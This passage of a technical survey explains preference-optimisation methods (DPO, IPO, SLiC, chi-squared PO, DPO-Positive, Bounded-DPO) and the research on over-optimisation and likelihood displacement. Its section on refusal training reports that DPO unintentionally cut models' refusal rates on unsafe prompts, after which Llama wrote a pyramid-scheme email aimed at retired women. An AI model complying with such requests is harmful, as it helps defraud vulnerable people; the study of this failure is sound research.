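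People rarely all agree on open-ended tasks, but preference data often look unanimous because only one person judged each pair. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer story A to story B. With beta at 1, training should make A 4 times as likely relative to B. With a single judge, the share preferring A in the data is either 100 per cent or zero, and even three judges would all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When the judgements are unanimous, the DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen story becomes more likely relative to the other.

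A reward model trained on the same labels would also fit them best with an infinite gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF works better on such labels because reward models in practice underfit them and never reach extreme scores. The policy then trains on moderate rewards, which the KL penalty can balance. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

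### IPO: a finite target

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), does not assume Bradley-Terry. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the model that generated the data, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the quantity that competes with the penalty has a ceiling. The resulting loss on a preference pair, written with DPO's implicit rewards, is

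$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Multiplying the expression in brackets by beta turns it into DPO's margin minus 0.5. IPO's loss on every pair is therefore lowest at a margin of 0.5, and it rises if the margin goes above or below that.

If many people judge a pair, their conflicting labels pull the margin in both directions, and the best compromise is $\alpha-0.5$. The table compares this with DPO's ideal margin for a pair considered on its own. The last two columns show the factor by which training should multiply the odds in favour of the preferred response when beta is 0.1.

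| Judges who prefer it | Margin, DPO | Margin, IPO | Odds multiplied by, DPO | Odds multiplied by, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1 million | 20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | infinite | 148 |

Chen and colleagues show that, because of this ceiling, a policy that meets IPO's target exactly still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ units of log-probability. In the DPO example where the reference model favoured the rejected response by 10 units, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would leave that response 148 times as likely as the preferred one.

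Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left experiments on language models to others. One problem had three possible responses and three judgements: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to A at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large.

### The win rate rises and then falls

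In June 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues published such experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, an older method, at seven values of beta each. In their setup the methods differ only in how the loss depends on the margin $m$:

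| Method | Loss | Effect of a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Loss keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Loss stays at zero once $m$ reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Loss rises again once $m$ exceeds 1 |

Their version of IPO has a target margin of 1 instead of 0.5, so at the same beta it allows twice the change in log-probability.

Each run lasted one epoch. At four points during training and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose at first and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a small beta, most runs did best after about 25 per cent of the epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence continued to grow. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on the Anthropic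 conversations, so the problem is not specific to summaries.

These results suggest that the infinite ideal gap is only part of the explanation. SLiC's loss does not fall further once a margin exceeds 1, but SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO. The decline also began in the first quarter of an epoch, when the policy had seen no pair more than once and so could not have memorised pairs through repetition.

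IPO resisted over-optimisation better than the other methods. It ended with a lower KL divergence at the same beta, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. The smaller IPO models still over-optimised, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) goes too far in describing IPO as resolving DPO's over-optimisation.

Model size made a large difference. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did from theirs, had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation. The team lacked the resources to test larger models, so it is unclear how far this trend continues.

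The team also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF, using the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, not this formula in particular. Each setting had only one run, and a win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the general shape is more reliable than any single point.

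Excess length did not explain the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added R-DPO's length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it still over-optimised, perhaps more than before.

### A lower loss does not mean better text

For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate was almost unrelated to its implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate equally poorly.

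Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that if the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, implicit-reward accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its highest possible value. For example, if the loss is 0.005 above its lowest value, accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below its highest. But accuracy, like the loss, can improve while both responses become less likely, and it does not measure the text that the policy writes instead. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also notes that no theory links a given fall in DPO's loss to a rise in expected reward.

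The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may therefore not be the best one. To find the best, developers have to generate responses and have a person or a model judge them.

### Why it happens without a reward model

In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so any error in the implicit reward is also an error in the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that training on good comparisons produces errors on other responses because the comparisons leave the policy heavily underdetermined.

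Their smallest example has one prompt, three possible answers and two contradictory judgements: one person preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody judged $y_3$. Assume that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The average DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ must be equally likely. The loss places no condition on $y_3$:

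| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 1.04 |

All three policies are optimal, including the one that almost always gives the answer nobody judged. RLHF's objective would separate them, because it charges the policy for its KL divergence. With the same reward for all three answers, the reference policy would win. (A reward model could still overrate $y_3$, of course.)

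The example uses contradictory judgements only so that the loss has a finite minimum. With a single judgement, the loss would still depend only on the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $y_3$ could still have any share of the probability. Almost all possible responses are, like $y_3$, absent from a real dataset.

IPO has the same problem. Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single optimum, but only if the data can include every response that the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives an example with three answers, much like the one above, in which one answer never appears in the data and IPO has infinitely many solutions.

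When many policies are optimal, the outcome depends on where training starts, how long it lasts and how the network generalises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied this in a small artificial language, a tree with three options at each step. They fine-tuned a recurrent neural network on three paths through the tree, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few paths that were not in the data. DPO's results varied a lot between repeated runs, and in some it kept much of the probability on the preferred path. A single preference is an extreme case, but the experiment used no human judges or pretrained models, so they cannot explain the drift.

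Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, locate the weakness in the part of the loss that restrains the policy. Near the start of training, when the margin $m$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$0.693-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

The term $-m/2$ pushes the margin up and $m^2/8$ holds it back. If the responses in each pair come from the current policy, the restraining term has on average the same effect on the gradient as a KL penalty. With offline pairs, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference model. As the policy moves away, the term still restrains it on the old responses but can push probability towards responses outside the data. In a toy problem with four responses, the gradient of this term closely matched that of the KL divergence when beta was large, but could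 point in the opposite direction when beta was very small.

### How likely should the preferred response be?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that preferred responses can be made too likely, even though keeping them likely is an obvious precaution against probability shifting to unseen responses. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems.

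Quality was highest when the preferred responses had an intermediate probability. A hump-shaped curve fitted the relation between their log-probability and the win probability about 25 per cent better than a straight line did. The policies with the largest gap between preferred and rejected responses were not the best. Answer length had no significant correlation with the log-probability of the preferred responses, so it did not explain this pattern.

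Policies that gave preferred responses a high probability did better on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but their answers were less varied across prompts. Letting that probability fall a little made answers more varied and raised the win probability. When the probability of preferred responses fell further, variety continued to increase but quality dropped, because the models began to use irrelevant or nonsensical words.

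Shi, Land and colleagues conclude that moderate variety helps a model handle new prompts. Their evidence is a correlation, since the same training settings changed both variety and quality. They measure variety across prompts by counting distinct word sequences, so nonsense also raises the score. The prompts included coding, closed questions and requests for a specific length, so the study does not directly show how much variety is best for stories or advice.

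They also tested adding an SFT term to DPO, at three values of beta and four weights for that term. When the term changed the probability of preferred responses, it could improve or reduce quality, depending on which side of the hump the policy was on, but it had little effect on quality when that probability barely changed.

### Stopping early or raising beta

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, and the results on Reddit summaries suggest that it can recover much of the lost quality. But it is hard to know when to stop if the loss is no guide. Shi, Land and colleagues propose two signals that can be measured without a judge: the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them, and the total probability of those tokens. A developer would need to monitor both, because the entropy behaved differently depending on the loss. With DPO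 and IPO, it rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the SLiC-type loss, it kept rising while the total probability of the ten tokens declined, so the model chose unlikely tokens more and more often.

Raising beta also works to some extent. Azar and colleagues' warning concerns the end point of training, which a one-epoch run does not reach. In practice, a larger beta did keep the KL divergence lower, but a policy that stays close to the reference model also gains less from the preference data. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that a model required to answer in a strict format often broke it when trained with DPO at a low beta, and also had trouble following it at a very high beta. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh samples, produced the right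 format every time, even with no KL penalty. In the tree experiment, probability moved to unseen paths at all three values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.5.

### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. It grows only with the logarithm of $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so making a response vastly more likely costs relatively little. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with $z$ itself. Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties changes the implicit reward from $\beta\log z$ to

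$$\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

The method, chi-squared preference optimisation, differs from DPO in using this expression and in limiting the size of the margin. If a response becomes 10 times as likely, its implicit reward rises by 2.3 beta in DPO and by 11.3 beta here, so the policy reaches the same margin with a much smaller increase in the response's probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most about 10 times as likely as before, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

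Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs only enough data to cover the policy one hopes to match, while DPO may need data covering every policy it could learn. In an example they constructed, their method's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times the data. DPO's error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the logarithm of that number, so halving it can mean going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

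They also trained models on the Reddit summaries. The table shows win rates (%) with standard errors over three runs.

| Epochs | DPO, beta 0.05 | DPO, beta 0.005 | Chi-squared, beta 0.05 | Chi-squared, beta 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

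With the smaller beta, DPO collapsed, while the new method got only slightly worse. At the standard setting, a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, the two performed almost equally, and neither did better at any other setting. The new method also over-optimised when training at that beta continued for four epochs. On this evidence, Huang and colleagues have made DPO much less sensitive to bad settings but have not improved on a well-tuned run.

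One possible reason why some over-optimisation remains is that, in the formula, $z$ is close to zero when a response becomes much less likely, which makes the implicit reward almost the same as DPO's. In the earlier example, the preferred response lost 10 units of log-probability and the rejected one lost 30. The margin is still 2, so the loss does not penalise both responses becoming rare. The proof deals with unseen responses by assuming that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every possible response, but the limit in the loss applies only to responses in the data.

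In the theoretical paper *Square$χ$PO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the logarithmic loss in this method with a squared one and proved stronger guarantees for data with corrupted or privacy-protected labels.

### Reweighting pairs and softening labels

Nguyen and colleagues try to correct the restraining term without generating new text. They multiply each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' ratios $z$, capped to prevent extreme weights. This reduces the influence of pairs that the current policy would no longer generate, which imitates training on fresh samples. They report less over-optimisation than with DPO, particularly at small beta, and better results than other remedies.

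For long responses, these weights can become tiny. If the preferred response gains 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 15, the pair's weight is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, even though training has worked as intended. If the two responses lose 10 and 30 units, the weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Such pairs effectively drop out of training, so part of the benefit may come from stopping early on each pair.

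*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) returns to Azar and colleagues' point about the missing reward model. Versions of DPO that run in several rounds usually outperform the offline version, and controlled experiments showed that a key reason was their use of a separate preference model. Zhang's method first trains such a model, then transfers its knowledge to the policy. A preference model can supply probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. If it gives the preferred response an 80 per cent chance of winning, DPO's ideal margin for that pair is 1.39 rather than infinity. The method brings back a model that DPO was meant to eliminate, but the policy still needs no reinforcement learning.

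### What this means for ORPO

None of these studies tested ORPO. It has no reference model and so no beta to vary, but researchers could still measure its KL divergence from the pretrained model and check whether quality rises and then falls.

ORPO's odds-ratio term has the same weakness as DPO's loss, since it keeps falling as the odds ratio grows, but the SFT term removes much of the freedom that DPO leaves. In the example with three answers and two contradictory judgements, the odds-ratio term is 0.693 for all three policies in the table. The SFT term is 1.10 for the uniform policy, 0.69 for the policy that splits its probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and 5.30 for the one that almost always gives $y_3$. The policy that splits its probability is therefore ORPO's single best policy here, and it never gives $y_3$, the answer that nobody judged.

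That is a safe choice if unseen answers are likely to be bad. But when the prompt asks for a story, most good answers are unseen, and a loss that concentrates probability on the examples may lead to the problem that Shi, Land and colleagues found at high likelihoods. An SFT term is not a reliable safeguard either. Huang and colleagues show that DPO with an added SFT term also fails in the example they constructed, though ORPO's loss is different enough that the proof does not apply to it.

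In the original comparison of ORPO with DPO, Hong and colleagues chose their DPO checkpoints for Phi-2 and the OPT models by evaluation loss. Since that loss is a poor guide to quality, some of the DPO models that ORPO beat may already have been trained past their peak.

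## 2024: why the preferred response can become less likely

The worked example for DPO showed that the loss can improve while both responses in a pair lose probability. In February 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported in *Smaug* that this happens in practice. They suspected that the cause was pairs whose two responses differ by only a few tokens, and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive. Other groups saw the same fall in probability and attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of pairs in the dataset or the SFT stage before DPO.

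In *Unintentional Unalignment* (October 2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Readers lose nothing if a preferred story becomes less likely because other good stories have become more likely.

### One prompt and one word

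To rule out the earlier explanations, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO with a beta of 0.1. They repeated the experiment with up to ten prompts for each pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the stable runs.

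| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other spellings of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
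| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred response's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. It also fell in models trained without the SFT stage, so displacement does not require any of the causes proposed earlier.

The largest fall in the table is harmless, since Llama only switched from "Yes" to "yes", with or without a space in front. The shifts towards the opposite meaning are more worrying, but they were brief. In OLMo's runs with "No" and "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the words that had gained most, and " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The table records the largest drop between any two points in training, so a preferred word can appear in it and still finish above its starting probability, as several did. In Llama's runs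 with "Sure" and "Yes", "Sure" ended 0.86 higher than it began.

### How probability reaches a third word

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that logit.

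For one-token responses, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose hidden states have two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. With the output vectors below, the difference is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). The table shows the effect of moving the hidden state by this difference.

| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
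|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Rejected | (2, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Third | (−1, 1) | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

(The hidden state starts at (0, 2), and the third token has a fixed offset of −2 that brings its logit to zero.)

With beta at 0.1, the step lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.598, because the preferred token goes from 7 times as likely as the rejected one to 55 times as likely. But the preferred token also becomes less likely. The third token's probability rises by 0.39, and the rejected token started with a probability of only 0.11, so most of that gain came from the preferred token.

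The preferred and rejected vectors overlap, and subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the difference between their vectors contains little of that meaning and may point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues measured these difference vectors in the real models. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma 2B, the vector had a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer for all six pairs of words.

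They also prove that, in this one-token setting, the preferred token never loses probability if the hidden state is frozen and only the output vectors can change. The preferred token can therefore lose probability only when the hidden state moves, which affects every token at once.

### Which pairs cause the fall

For longer responses, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

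$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term is the direct upward push on the preferred response. The second is the part of the downward push on the rejected response that carries over to the preferred one. This second effect can exceed the first only if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger, which means the rejected response must be longer, less likely or otherwise more sensitive to training.

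Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper substitute, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which needs only one pass through the data:

$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The CHES score has the same form as the expression above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. The derivation simplifies the exact formula by setting many coefficients to 1. In practice about 69 per cent of them were positive, so the score needed testing.

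The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The likelihood of preferred responses fell more with every increase in the group's score. In the lowest group, preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits separating the two responses, which was Pal and colleagues' explanation, did not predict the fall.

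Much of this ranking depends on response length. Over 99 per cent of the hidden-state products in Llama 3 8B were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. One high-scoring pair had a preferred response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. One low-scoring pair matched a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token reply that contained no recipe. The test shows that CHES finds troublesome pairs, but it does not establish that similarity of meaning is the reason they are troublesome.

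### Training a model to refuse less

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models better at refusing dangerous requests. Each model wrote two replies to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge labelled the replies, and refusals counted as preferred. When both replies refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

DPO training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models already refused most requests before training, so both replies were refusals in over 70 per cent of the preference pairs. When DPO made the rejected refusal less likely, the preferred refusal also became less likely, and compliant replies became more likely. After training, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired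 women into a pyramid scheme, which it had originally refused to do.

The team then tried three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, using pairs in which other models wrote a clear refusal and a clearly compliant response, and keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
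|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, clear-cut pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The SFT term and the filter both prevented the drop in refusals, but the filter raised refusal rates more. The SFT term also reversed the fall in the probability of preferred responses, whereas under the filter they still lost a great deal of probability. Most pairs in the filtered data contrasted a refusal with compliance, so that probability presumably moved to other refusals. A model's behaviour can therefore improve even when the preferred responses become much less likely.

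The filter left fewer than 20 pairs, and results were similar with up to 15 per cent of the data. So little data may be enough to reinforce one habit in a model that already has it. Razin and colleagues did not test whether such filtering helps with general instructions, where discarding 85 per cent of the pairs would do much more harm. Stories also have no obvious equivalent of the line between refusing and complying, and two good stories may well be similar in style.

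### Pushing down what was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had described a related mechanism in July. When training lowers the probability of one token, the others must gain what it loses, but they do not gain equally. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the logits lowers the rejected token's logit by $\eta(1-\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is its probability, and raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\pi_i$, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

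The table shows one step with $\eta=1$ on a vocabulary of four tokens.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D, which already had almost no probability, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C, and what they lose goes to A. Pushing down A raises all the others a little. Ren and Sutherland call the first result the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected text is improbable, as text written by people or other models often is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect reinforces itself, because DPO keeps making the rejected response less likely.

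The squeeze cancels out at the first token of a pair because both responses follow the same prompt. The upward push on one token and the downward push on the other leave the logits of all other tokens unchanged. Once the texts diverge, the downward push on the rejected text is no longer offset, and it affects predictions in other contexts through the network's shared parameters.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked several kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. Over eight epochs, this total rose from −113 to −63, faster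 than SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves, from −130 to −90.

Small changes like these compound over long free text. If the probability of the most likely token rises from 0.80 to 0.89 at every position, the chance of picking the most likely token 20 times in a row rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. This would produce more stock phrasing, and repetition when the most likely continuation already appears in the text. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a likely explanation of repetitive output, although their main experiments track probabilities, not repeated phrases. The explanation would fit the string of "when"s that unlikelihood training produced in the original DPO study.

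Eight epochs is long for DPO training. The concentration may take time to appear, which would fit the early rise in entropy that Shi, Land and colleagues observed.

The remedy based on this theory is to fine-tune on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO does not push down improbable text. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse, with a win rate of 47 per cent against ordinary SFT. After two epochs of DPO, it beat the ordinary pipeline in 65 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 52 per cent of those judged by Claude, so the judges disagreed on whether the method mattered much. After four epochs, the figures were 69 and 60 per cent. On this evidence, making rejected responses more probable, which Hong and colleagues wanted ORPO to prevent, can be useful if DPO comes next.

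### Why some fall is expected

In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued in April that the preferred response should become less likely. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

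The KL divergence on the right is the forward KL, which takes the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. It is positive whenever the two models differ, so the reference model's own responses must then have lost log-probability on average.

Even perfect training can make preferred responses less likely. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy for the three bedtime stories makes the best story 2.6 times as likely as it was under the reference model, but the log ratio averaged over the reference model's samples is −0.33. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its samples, so their log ratio is also negative on average.

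As evidence, the team trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries with and without SFT beforehand. With SFT, the implicit rewards of both responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

This is a good reason not to treat every fall in the preferred response's probability as a fault, especially on open-ended tasks. A dataset might contain one good story out of millions, and a policy that learns to write the others has to take probability from other responses, which may include the one in the dataset. But the identity gives only the direction of the change. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs DPO policies whose forward KL is arbitrarily large, so the identity can hold whether the fall is harmless or ruinous. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues did not relate the size of the fall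 to the quality of the summaries, and they warn that DPO may be moving probability from all the data to extrapolated responses. Their account also does not predict the falls that occurred without SFT in the single-word experiments.

### Changing the loss

Most remedies make the loss distinguish a preferred response that rises from one that falls.

**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

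$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\kappa\max(0,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty.

**An SFT term.** Several groups add $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the DPO loss, with $\alpha$ as its weight.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push on that response's probability.

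**Bounded-DPO**, proposed in *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. If the two are weighted equally, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability. At a beta of 0.1, cutting the policy's probability for the rejected response to zero then adds only 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from making the preferred response more likely.

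The table applies each loss to the two outcomes that DPO could not tell apart, with beta at 0.1.

| Loss | Start | Preferred up, rejected down | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| DPO-Positive, $\kappa$ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 3.049 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 12.693 | 11.627 | 13.127 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.180 | 0.252 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal shares | 0.693 | 0.449 | 1.263 |

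All four remedies favour the outcome in which the preferred response becomes more likely. But the DPO-Shift loss still improves when both responses become less likely, so the method reduces displacement without ruling it out. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift's benefit to the preferred response in a single step is proportional to $1-f$ and to the overlap between the two responses' gradients. The overlap was positive for 71 per cent of pairs in the UltraFeedback test set. Some of those pairs barely differ, and in one, both responses are "Female." The method also reduces the margin between the responses, which is why the researchers recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

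The SFT term is effective but hard to tune. Cho and colleagues point out that it pushes up the likelihood of the preferred response with constant strength, while DPO's push weakens as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the SFT term's push starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses. Adding the SFT term pushed the preferred response's probability towards 1 and moved the policy far from the reference model. DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO raised the preferred response's likelihood more moderately and kept the policy close to the reference model.

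These differences had only a small effect on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions:

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| ORPO | 25.81 | not tested |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest at both sizes, but with 541 test prompts and one run per method, gaps of a point or two could be due to chance. IFEval checks requirements such as format, so its scores do not measure prose quality.

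Two later proposals specifically address squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push only once the rejected response has become very unlikely, on the grounds that most rejected responses still carry useful information. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the loss, so that errors grow more slowly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

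### Changing the penalty

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (February 2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues traced part of the problem to the KL penalty. They show that DPO's loss also follows from a different objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If $t$ is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, the KL penalty function is $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. This does no harm when the penalty covers all responses, because their probabilities must add up to 1. When it covers only two, the penalty is lowest if both fall to about 37 per cent of their reference probability and the rest goes to responses outside the data.

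If some unseen response is at least as good as those in the data, the best policy under that objective reduces each seen response to at most 37 per cent of its old probability, a fall of at least one unit of log-probability. This does not explain why the log-probability of preferred refusals fell by 48.

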